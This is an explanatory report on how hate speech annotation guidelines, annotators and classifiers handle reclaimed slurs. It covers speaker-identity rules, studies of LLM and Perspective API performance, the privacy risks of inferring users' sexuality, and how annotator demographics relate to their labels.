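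These decisions can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes, because the Board chooses its cases and this type of decision covers only those in which Meta has already admitted an error. By June 2026, Meta had not published the reviewer accuracy figures the Board requested in 2024.

Before reviewers can apply an exception, Meta has to decide which words are slurs. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns "tugeges", which Meta listed in January 2024 as an insult to Kikuyu people. By then many Kenyans used it for anyone who voted without thinking. Meta's software removed a political comment containing the word in early 2025, and Meta took it off the list that July, after the Board asked about it. The entry was out of date, and the exception for reclaimed use wouldn't have helped the user, who was making fun of a politician's supporters.

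### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whoever writes a guideline also has to decide whether annotators should apply the rule or give their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Under a prescriptive guideline, annotators might judge whether a post meets stated criteria for hate speech, while under a descriptive one they might answer the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"

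In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the same posts tended to divide annotators given only a short definition and annotators asked for their personal feelings. They infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views. If so, a one-sentence definition of toxicity produces something close to an opinion survey, even if its author meant it as a rule. The effect may be smaller for ordinary posts, because the experiment used only posts that had divided earlier annotators.

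The choice matters most when communities disagree. Suppose most queer people in their twenties are happy for straight neighbours to say "queer", but most in their sixties are not. Whoever writes a prescriptive guideline has to pick one answer. If a 65-year-old annotator follows her own view instead, her label counts as an error, and readers can't tell from the other annotators' agreement that her generation sees the word differently. However, the rule is written down, so she can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues warn that a prescriptive guideline may ignore minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

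A descriptive guideline lets both generations record what they think, but it needs far more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of them. One study they cite used 641 annotators for only 15 posts. With three annotators per post, the designer can't tell whether one dissenting answer reflects a generation's view or a mistake, and a majority vote would discard it either way.

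A platform needs a rule to decide which posts to remove, while a researcher studying how a community reads a word needs its members' opinions. For reclaimed words, it makes sense to survey the people the word names first, then write a rule for each community whose answers differ. Labelling that neither applies one clear standard nor measures a range of opinions is worse. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a widely used set of tweets that has both failings, whose annotators had a brief definition that depended partly on the author's apparent intent.

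### Three versions of one rule

Suppose a guideline lists "queer" as a slur and its author is choosing between three versions of a rule:

- Speaker rule: a post that calls someone a slur is harmful unless its author belongs to the group the slur names.
- Intent rule: a post that calls someone a slur is harmful unless the text makes clear that its author means no contempt.
- Self-reference rule: a post that calls someone a slur is harmful unless its author is talking about themselves.

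If annotators know who wrote each post, the rules give these labels:

| Author and target | Post | Speaker rule | Intent rule | Self-reference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesbian, about herself | "I'm the new queer on the third floor, come and say hi!" | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| A lesbian, about a neighbour | "There's a new queer on the third floor" | Not harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
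| A gay man, about the neighbour | "The new queer on the third floor makes the rest of us look ridiculous" | Not harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| A straight woman, about the neighbour | "There's a new queer on the third floor and I'm baking a welcome cake!" | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |

Only the lesbian's post about herself gets the same label under all three rules. Under most theories of reclamation, both of the lesbian's posts are acceptable and the gay man's is not, but none of the rules gives that result. The speaker rule treats the gay man's post as acceptable, and the other two treat the lesbian's post about her neighbour as unacceptable. The theories differ on the straight woman's post, so it is less useful for choosing between the rules.

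The speaker rule does even worse when annotators see only the text. Nothing in "There's a new queer on the third floor" shows that a lesbian wrote it, so a cautious annotator will mark this friendly post as harmful. The gay man's phrase "the rest of us" identifies him as gay, so the annotator will exempt his insult.

The intent rule avoids this problem by relying only on the text, but it can't distinguish the lesbian from her hostile colleague, who posts the same eight words. Both posts are removed because neither writer's attitude is clear. An exemption therefore needs an instruction for cases where the relevant fact is missing, and annotators should be able to answer "can't tell". Otherwise they have to guess, and nobody can later tell which labels were guesses.

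### "Reclaimed" is not the opposite of "derogatory"

The speaker rule excuses the gay man because he belongs to the group, but membership is only evidence about his attitude. Gay men in a study by Mauro Bianchi and colleagues recalled that other gay men sometimes use these words as insults too.

A better rule would count a post as harmful if it expresses contempt for people because of their group, whoever wrote it. Annotators who knew the authors would then label the gay man's and the colleague's posts harmful, but not the straight woman's post or either of the lesbian's. They would still have to judge each author's attitude, but they would no longer have to ignore it when the author belonged to the group.

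Treating the two words as opposites also leaves no label for uses that are neither. Chance and Chang needed a yes/no label, so they merged the two kinds of reclamation that annotators could choose and counted the remaining answer, "neither", as derogatory or hateful. But someone who writes "That word is a slur, please don't use it" is neither reclaiming the word nor derogating anyone. Such uses can be common. In Kurrek and colleagues' corpus, 42% of comments were neither derogatory nor appropriative, although the researchers had deliberately sought varied uses. The form of the n-word that some speakers use to mean "I" would also be labelled derogatory if annotators saw no pride or camaraderie in it.

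The simplest remedy is to ask annotators separately whether the author expresses contempt and whether the author is reclaiming the word. A greeting between friends gets "no" and "yes", the gay man's insult gets "yes" and "no", and a request to stop using the word gets "no" to both. Someone who proudly calls herself queer while sneering at bisexual people who do the same might get "yes" to both.

### Recording the reason for a label

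Annotators could also record which parts of the guideline apply to a post and leave the label to a later step. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. Annotators match each text to the relevant criteria without ever seeing the labels, and the researchers then convert the criteria into labels.

For the posts about the third floor, the criteria might be whether the author calls someone a slur, belongs to the group, is talking about themselves, makes goodwill clear in the text, or expresses contempt. A designer could work out the labels under all three rules from one round of annotation and change the rule later without hiring annotators again. If Meta's moderators had recorded their reasons this way, Meta might have found out why three of them objected to the Arabic post.

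The method may also make annotators check exemptions they would otherwise skip. Ruggeri and colleagues compared it with ordinary labelling in a small experiment where two annotators used each method to label 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Those who assigned labels directly said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. A post containing the f-word may look easy, so an annotator labelling directly could mark it harmful without checking the exemption.

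Recording criteria took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60. The two annotators who recorded them also agreed less about the criteria than about the labels. Alpha for the criteria was 0.29 in the first batch and 0.39 in the second, compared with 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels. The gap is partly because there were twelve criteria and only two labels, but it also means that people can agree on a label for different reasons. Two annotators might both clear the lesbian's post, one because she seems friendly and the other because she seems to be gay, and they would then disagree about the gay man's post.

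## Telling annotators and models who is speaking

Annotators can't easily apply an exemption for in-group authors if they don't know who wrote the post. Researchers have therefore told annotators about the author, asked them to imagine an author, or given software the author's profile. Researchers can show fairly easily that these methods change the labels, but it is much harder to show that they make the labels more accurate.

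### A tweet's dialect and its author's likely race

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, first examined two large collections of labelled tweets. A classifier trained on one collection classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. In the other collection, the words that counted most towards a "hateful" label were the singular and plural of the n-word without its final "r". When the researchers left out tweets containing these words, the correlation between African American English and "hateful" labels fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

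They then ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw an estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

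| What workers saw | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend anyone, but only race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves.

However, the instructions also told the two informed groups that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the r-less n-word as an example. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about the author from the effect of being told how to use that knowledge. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so some of the "yes" answers that disappeared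 may have been right.

The information was a guess based on dialect, but some Black people don't write in African American English, and some people who write in it aren't Black. In a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, the dialect estimate correlated only weakly (0.21) with being African American. Workers could tick a box if they thought the estimate was wrong.

### One post, two supposed authors

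Dorn and colleagues avoided guessing by asking for two labels. They built their data set, QueerReclaimLex, from tweets by people whose Twitter profiles listed non-binary pronouns. They chose tweets that seemed to use a slur in a friendly way but that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, and replaced each slur with a blank. This gave them 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", which they filled with eight slurs, including "queer", the f-word and the t-word.

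Two of the six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each post, once for each supposed author. They answered "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain", and also recorded whether the text itself implied an in-group author.

The annotators labelled 15.5% of posts harmful if written by an in-group author (kappa 0.80) and 82.4% harmful if written by an out-group author (kappa 0.60). The researchers removed 88 posts that one annotator had called harmful and the other not harmful. The remaining labels therefore show more agreement than the annotators actually had, and so do the kappas if the researchers calculated them after the removal.

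Annotators were more likely to label in-group authors' posts "harmful" when the authors used the slur for another person or a group. They never did so when an in-group author was recalling an occasion when someone had used the slur. They were less likely to label out-group authors' posts harmful when the authors were quoting a slur, discussing it or objecting to it, though they were also often uncertain about those posts.

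The gap between 15.5% and 82.4% probably exaggerates how much the author's group membership matters in ordinary posts. Part of the gap comes from the guideline, since nine of its eleven criteria for harm apply only to out-group authors. The choice of posts also keeps the in-group figure low, because in-group authors wrote the original tweets and the researchers picked ones that looked friendly.

The out-group author is imaginary and often implausible. For 464 posts, both annotators agreed that the text clearly came from an in-group member. In one template, the author jokes that not everyone in the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". An annotator who has to imagine an outsider writing this may well picture someone mocking the group. So the 82.4% mostly describes reactions to outsiders who imitate in-group speech, and the posts outsiders actually write may be different.

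### What five older models did with the same information

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers (Detoxify and Perspective API) and three language models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B). The first version of the prompt gave the language models the definition of harm and a post to score. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post," and the third also included four worked examples with explanations.

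Their headline result concerns the 464 posts with a clearly in-group author, on which no model scored above 0.24 on a measure called F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × harmful posts flagged / (all posts flagged + all harmful posts)

F1 is nearly always low when few posts are harmful, so a score of 0.24 out of 1 is less bad than it sounds. Every recall that Dorn and colleagues report for these posts is a multiple of 1/15, such as 0.33, 0.73 or 0.93, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. A model that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 449 would flag 60 posts, and its F1 would be 30 / (60 + 15), or 0.40.

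The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that a model flags, is more informative here. It can be worked out roughly from the published figures. Given only the text, LLaMA 2 caught 13 of the 15 harmful posts with a precision of 0.06, so it flagged about 13 / 0.06 = 217 posts. About 204 of those were harmless, which is 45% of 449. The same calculation gives these approximate rates for the other prompts and models, with the number of harmful posts caught in brackets:

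| Model | Text only | Told the author is in-group | Also given worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% (14) | 35% (12) | 15–22% (11) |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% (13) | 45% (13) | 15% (11) |
| Mistral | 27% (11) | 11% (6) | 5% (5) |

Rounding in the published figures could move most of these rates by a few percentage points. GPT-3.5 has a range in the last column because its published F1 doesn't match its precision and recall.

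Telling GPT-3.5 and Mistral about the author clearly reduced their false positives, while LLaMA 2's clearly fell only when it was given worked examples as well. Mistral with worked examples had the highest F1, 0.24, but missed ten of the 15 harmful posts. LLaMA 2 with worked examples scored 0.23 and missed only four. A platform mainly trying to avoid wrongful removals would prefer Mistral, while one that also wants to catch in-group abuse would prefer LLaMA 2. With only 15 harmful posts, though, either model's recall could easily differ in another sample.

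F1 is misleading in the opposite direction when the supposed author is out-group, making poor performance look respectable. Telling GPT-3.5 that the author was out-group raised its score from 0.72 to 0.81, but a program that flagged every post would score about 0.90, because 82.4% of those posts were harmful.

The language models' scores also depended less on which slur a post contained as the prompt included more context. With text only, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% in the human labels.

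It is less clear how current models would do. Chance and Chang's 2026 audit doesn't answer this, because its prompts added definitions of reclaimed use, not the author's identity. Models somewhat newer than those in Dorn and colleagues' study do respond to a speaker's identity, even when it shouldn't matter. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same jokes with the speaker and listener swapped. The models judged whether the speaker's intention was benign (−1), uncertain (0) or malicious (+1).

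All five models rated the jokes that mentioned no social group as more malicious when a white person told them to a Black person than the other way round, by between 0.13 and 0.47 points on average. For jokes about a group that neither person belonged to, the difference was between 0.46 and 0.80. If a platform attached authors' identities to every post, a model could therefore rate a harmless joke about parking as more malicious because its author is white. It would be safer to give the model the author's identity only when a post contains a word whose meaning depends on it.

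### The speaker a label assumes

Most classifiers and most annotators receive no information about the author. A single label therefore depends on a guess about who is speaking, even if the guess is unintended.

Dorn and colleagues' figures show how much the guess matters. If a share p of authors is in-group and both groups post the same sentences, the share of harmful posts is:

0.155p + 0.824(1 − p)

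Half of the posts are harmful when p, the in-group share of authors, is about 0.48. If 90% of authors are in-group, 22% of the posts are harmful, and if 10% are, 76% are harmful. So the better single guess for the same posts is "not harmful" on a forum for queer people and "harmful" on a site where most of the people posting them are outsiders.

The value of p should be the share of in-group members among people who post these words, not among all users. Suppose 5% of a platform's users are in-group and they use a slur 20 times as often as everyone else. They would then write slightly more than half of the posts containing it, so an annotator who assumed each author was an outsider, because most users are, would be wrong more often than not. The rest of the text also changes the odds, since a post that says "some of us" very probably comes from a member.

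There is some evidence about which speaker Perspective API's scores fit. Chance and colleagues compared its identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported as hate speech. A smaller average gap means a closer match:

| Word | Author supposed in-group | Author supposed out-group |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
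| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, the scores were much closer to what annotators would want if an outsider had written the posts. No post containing it scored below 0.40. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the in-group answers, and for the f-word, they were almost equally close to both.

Nobody at Google need have decided that people who post the n-word are outsiders. As Sap and colleagues point out, the people who labelled Perspective's training data saw text without any information about its author, so they had to rely on whatever author they imagined. The result could also come from a model that simply gives high scores to the word. Either way, a Black user's friendly post gets roughly the score that Black annotators would give it if a stranger to the community had written it. (Chance and colleagues' annotators often disagreed with one another, so these averages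 hide a wide range of opinion.)

### Sources of information about the speaker

To replace the guess, a designer needs information about the speaker. The main sources of that information differ in how much they reveal about real people.

| Source | What it provides | Personal data involved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed author | A label for each kind of author | None | Doesn't show which label applies to a real post |
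| Author's own statement | A claim of membership | Whatever the author chooses to disclose | Some people will lie and others will stay silent |
| Profile | A biography, pronouns or a flag | Text the author wrote for other purposes | Many profiles say nothing relevant |
| A model's inference | An estimate of membership | A guess about a sensitive trait | May be wrong, and others could misuse it |

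Asking annotators to suppose an author works well for building a data set. If they label "There's a new queer on the third floor" once as if a group member wrote it and once as if an outsider did, the designer can keep both labels without finding out who the author is. But a platform handling a real post must choose one label, so it has to guess unless it has another source of information about the author. All four sources also record group membership, which several theories of reclamation treat as only a clue to what the speaker is doing.

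### Biographies in the MultiPRIDE task

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. The task tested whether profiles help. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contained LGBTQ+ terms. Five native speakers judged whether the term in each post was reclaimed, and the majority judgement became the label. Some systems received only the post, while others also received the author's biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish.

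Systems with biographies scored lower than their text-only counterparts in 15 of 24 comparisons and higher in nine, counting the organisers' own baselines. The organisers had expected biographies to help, because reclamation depends so heavily on who is writing. The score averages F1 for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest rise was about 0.03 and the largest fall about 0.15. The Italian baseline improved from 0.873 to 0.898, while the Spanish one stayed at about 0.70.

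Teams whose scores fell blamed the content of the biographies. Many biographies contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", and one team thought adding them to the post diluted the signs of reclamation in it. A third team's model handled emojis badly because it had been trained on text without them, which lowered its performance more on biographies than on tweets.

The posts may also have been too easy to classify without knowing the author. The organisers had searched for posts that contained words like "pride" and "rainbow" as well as an LGBTQ+ term, so the surrounding text often showed whether the term was reclaimed. In the Italian test set, rearranged spellings of one slur for gay men were reclaimed every time, while "trans" was not reclaimed in 451 of 456 cases. A model could do well by learning those words, so adding the author's biography could improve its results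 only a little.

Another possible reason is that annotators decided mainly from the post. A model that correctly worked out who the author was would then sometimes disagree with them, which would lower its score. So these results show that biographies did little to predict this set of labels, but who wrote the posts could still matter.

### Inferring membership with a model

One entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026), went further and estimated whether each tweet's author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. Tedeschini and Fasulo gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 each tweet and its author's biography, with instructions to output 1 if the author belonged to the community and 0 if not. It output 1 for about 40% of the examples in each language. They used these outputs to train a smaller model to detect signs of membership, then combined it with a second model for detecting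 reclaimed use.

The extra step didn't help. On the development data, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a plain model that read the same tweet and biography. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.28 and p = 0.17), but five training runs per system are too few to show that the two are equally good. In the competition, its better entry scored 0.856 in Italian, below the organisers' baseline of 0.898, and 0.695 in Spanish, close to the baseline's 0.697.

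Nobody checked whether DeepSeek correctly identified which writers were members. The smaller model reproduced DeepSeek's answers 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, but this only measures how well it imitated DeepSeek. Even correct answers would have been an imperfect guide to reclaimed use, because annotators labelled only 15–19% of the posts reclaimed, while DeepSeek counted about 40% of the writers as members.

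The system wrongly classified several openly hostile Italian tweets as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay people. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about the user may have outweighed the hostile text, though they couldn't confirm it. If so, the system misclassified posts that moderation is meant to remove because it estimated that the users belonged to the community.

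### False claims of membership

Asking authors to declare their group membership avoids having to infer it, but gives people a reason to lie if only in-group authors may use a slur. The hostile colleague, for example, could put a rainbow flag in his profile before he posts. None of the data sets above can show how often this would happen, because the people who wrote the texts in them had nothing to gain from a false claim.

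The damage from false declarations would depend on how many people lie and on what share of the people posting a slur belong to the group. Suppose 1,000 people post a slur, 60% of in-group members declare their membership and 5% of outsiders falsely claim it. If half of the 1,000 are members, there will be 300 true declarations and 25 false ones, so 8% are false. If only 50 are members, there will be 30 true declarations and about 48 false ones, so most are false. A platform could therefore reasonably trust declarations for one slur and not for another.

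A platform can limit the damage by using a declaration as evidence when a post is unclear, rather than as an exemption. The colleague's false claim might then excuse "There's a new queer on the third floor", but not an openly contemptuous post. This rule would also catch real members who use slurs to abuse one another.

Members who don't declare themselves are a harder problem. In the example with 500 members, there are 200 of them, and they get no benefit from the rule. Many could have good reasons for staying silent, such as a hostile family or employer. Cepollaro gives the example of Peter, a gay man who has told very few people that he is gay. A rule that depends on declarations would make him choose between coming out and having his posts removed.

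### Privacy and surveillance

Race and sexual orientation are also among the traits that privacy law protects most strictly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or concern sexual orientation only under specific exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has manifestly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this restriction also covers data that reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of a partner.

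This makes the sources of speaker information legally quite different. A supposed author involves no real person. A user may have given explicit consent if she ticks a box to say she is a lesbian after the platform explains how it will use the answer. A biography that says "pansexual" is arguably public information. A guess based on how someone writes would be much harder to justify, because the person has neither agreed to the guess nor published the information.

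Tedeschini and Fasulo recognise some of these concerns. They mention privacy, consent and stereotyping, and describe DeepSeek's answers as signs of affiliation or solidarity in a text, not facts about a person. They add on their project page that they don't endorse using the system to identify or expose anyone. But in their prompt they ask the model whether the user is part of the LGBT community, and tell it to consider the person's writing style. Producing these answers means making a list of people with a guess about each one's sexuality, whatever the answers are for.

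The objection is that such a list is dangerous even if its makers mean well. A government that punishes homosexuality could demand it, a hacker could steal it, and a future owner of the platform could use it for something else. The people most at risk would be the ones the exemption was supposed to help. A wrong guess can also hurt someone, since a straight man listed by mistake isn't much safer than a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality.

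Large platforms already infer a great deal about their users to sell advertising, but that doesn't make a further record harmless, and a record labelled "LGBT: yes" is easier to misuse than a collection of advertising interests. A better argument for inferring membership is that wrongful removals also harm queer and Black users, and a platform that refuses to learn anything about them will keep making those mistakes. This argument would be strong if inferred membership made moderation much more accurate. But it brought no measurable benefit in the one competition entry that tried it here, so there is nothing yet to weigh against the risk.

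### Showing the conversation instead

Reading the earlier conversation can also help annotators understand what a speaker means without being told who the speaker is. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 8,018 tweets with and without this context. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when workers saw the conversation, and was 6% for tweets with more than five earlier tweets to read.

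Workers also relied less on swearing when they saw the conversation. Its correlation with an "abusive" label was 0.39, compared with 0.77 when they saw a single tweet. This matters for reclaimed words, since an annotator who sees a slur on its own has little else to judge by. But the study covered abuse in general, so it doesn't show how much a conversation would help with slurs. As with Sap and colleagues' experiment, a drop in "abusive" labels doesn't necessarily mean the labels became more accurate.

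The earlier messages in a conversation are sometimes enough to show what a speaker means. "There's a new queer on the third floor" is clearly good news if the lesbian is answering a friend who asked whether she has any nice new neighbours, but clearly not if the colleague is replying to a complaint about "those people" moving in. The annotator can label both posts correctly without a field for either author's sexuality. The platform already has the earlier messages, and although it still has to protect them, especially in private groups, it doesn't have to sort its users by race or sexual orientation. If a post remains unclear, the platform could let the author explain what they meant when they appeal. Peter could then say that he was teasing a friend, without saying that he is gay.

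## Choosing annotators: what shared identity predicts

A designer who can't find out who wrote a post can still choose who labels it. For a reclaimed word, the obvious choice is members of the group it names, because they are more likely to know how people use it. One text in Chance and colleagues' collection paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Perspective API gave it a high identity-attack score, but few annotators wanted it reported.

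Labelling mistakes also harm members of the group. Gay neighbours have to read an insult if annotators wrongly clear the colleague's post about the "new queer on the third floor", and the lesbian loses her post if annotators wrongly flag it. This harm would be a reason to consult the group even if outsiders gave the same labels.

Neither argument implies that members of a group will agree with one another, or that a designer can predict an annotator's labels from their identity. The evidence for both claims is much weaker.

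### Three groups labelling the same comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) compared three pools of American annotators aged 18 to 35. Annotators in one pool identified as African American, in another as LGBTQ, and in the control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and the rest neither.

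The table shows how much higher or lower the odds of applying each label were in the two specialised pools than in the control pool.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +4% | +1% (not significant) |
| Identity attack | +10% | +6% |
| Insult | +8% | −6% |
| Profanity | +4% | +5% |
| Threat | +22% | +40% |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool labeled 10% of comments as identity attacks, 10% higher odds would mean that the LGBTQ pool labeled 10.9%. The differences for threats are larger, but threats were rare. In-group annotators were usually slightly more likely to see harm, so a designer who recruits them to keep friendly posts from being flagged may find that they flag more posts overall.

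The averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since two random groups of five from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point. Four of the five control annotators found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. All five LGBTQ annotators chose "toxic" for a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, but none of the control annotators did.

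Goyal and colleagues emphasise that 71% of the comments on which the pools' averages differed widely mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages were identical. But they had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the share in the whole sample. The screening may also have made the pools more alike. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of the practice questions correctly, and the recruiting company took those with the best scores.

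The researchers then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, but worst on ordinary news comments. It was better than the control model at scoring harmless comments containing "queer" below toxic comments without the word. The model trained on the African American pool's labels was worse at this than the control. A general pool of "minority annotators" would therefore be a poor substitute for people who know the particular word.

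### Beliefs as well as identities

Two annotators from the same group can hold very different beliefs about racism and free speech. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' identities and beliefs. In their first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. Participants also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including empathy and support for unrestricted speech.

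For anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted ratings much better than race did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, rated the posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about 26% (0.51²) of the variation in ratings. Black participants rated the same posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but that difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The comparison somewhat favors beliefs, because someone who denies that racism is a problem will almost by definition find fewer posts racist.

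The researchers had expected white participants to rate posts in African American English as more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference. Only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The racist beliefs scale was also a weak predictor, correlating at just 0.09 with ratings of these posts as racist.

None of those five posts contained a slur. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained the n-word without its final "r". More conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more racist, and the association was over twice as strong for posts with that word (a coefficient of 0.47, compared with 0.21 for all the posts in the dialect). So some annotators treated a common in-group word as racist, and more conservative annotators were more likely to do so.

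A designer would do better to record annotators' attitudes and publish them with the data, as Sap and colleagues recommend, than to hire only liberals, which would largely decide the labels in advance. Anyone using the labels could then check whether a "harmful" label on a greeting came mainly from people who object to the word in any context.

### Predicting one person's answers

Social scientists call the mistake of assuming that an individual will answer as their group does on average the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built models that predicted each annotator's toxicity labels, then added components for the annotator's demographic groups. The additions did not significantly improve the predictions.

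A larger follow-up suggests why. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators across five subjective tasks, including judging offensiveness and politeness. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

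When the training data included an annotator's other answers, demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID number alone. Neither helped when the annotator was new. The gains from demographics had come mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else shared. A description such as "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified a single person, so the model had learned that person's habits rather than anything about the group.

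These results don't rule out that identity affects how annotators label reclaimed words, because the four attributes did not include sexual orientation and none of the tasks was about slurs. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographics helped and identification numbers did not, so the result may depend on the data.

Demographics are more useful for predicting averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by dividing each answer into three parts:

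answer = general view of the text + shift associated with the annotator's groups + personal deviation

In three data sets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between annotators who labelled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Individual differences are much larger, but they tend to cancel out when many people's answers are averaged, while differences between groups remain.

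When Wang and colleagues prompted language models to reason about annotators' demographics, balanced accuracy for individual answers barely changed, from 0.587 to 0.588. But the average squared error for the whole population's judgement of a text fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

Measuring a group's view therefore takes far more annotators than most schemes have. Suppose 45% of older lesbians and 55% of younger ones think a post is harmful. With six annotators from each generation, the standard error of the difference is about 29 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a 10-point difference. With 400 from each, it is about 3.5 points.

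Agreement within a group is also often low outside the study of slurs. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement about offensive and toxic comments among Americans of the same party, the same gender or both. Alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.40. On comments about cable news videos, Republicans agreed slightly less with one another (0.14) than with everyone else (0.15).

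### Community members and three slurs

Shared identity might still matter more for a word that mainly one community uses in a friendly way. *IYKYK*, by Chance and colleagues, is the closest test of this. They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI. Of the 54 people who completed a screening form, 21 finished the task. Each received a $45 gift card for labelling 100 texts that contained one slur. The researchers gave them written definitions but no training, and advised them not to look anything up.

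Chance and Chang report that 146 of the 300 texts came directly from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a data set of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Annotators still had to suppose that a member of the group had written each one. Some said they often couldn't imagine the word in a text as reclaimed, which is understandable if someone wrote the text to imitate hate speech.

The table gives the seven questions and the alpha for each.

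| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in-group, is the use pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory, assuming nothing about the author? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context, such as a quotation or sarcasm? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
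| If the author is in-group, should a model report the text as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| If the author is out-group, should a model report it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement was low on every question. Annotators disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed at all, not just about which kind of reclamation. When the researchers merged pride and insular reclamation into one answer, alpha was still only 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and it fell to −0.03 for the n-word.

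Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but the instructions made that question harder to interpret. The instructions defined "derogatory" as expressing a low opinion, then added that it can include mock impoliteness. Friends who jokingly insult each other don't have a low opinion of each other, so an annotator could defend either answer. This may be one reason annotators called 58% of uses derogatory but wanted only 32% of texts reported if the author was in-group.

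The lowest alpha on a required question is −0.06, for reporting an outsider's use of the n-word. Annotators answered "yes" 54% of the time, so two answers picked at random would match about half the time. An alpha of −0.06 means pairs of annotators judging the same text matched slightly less often, about 47% of the time.

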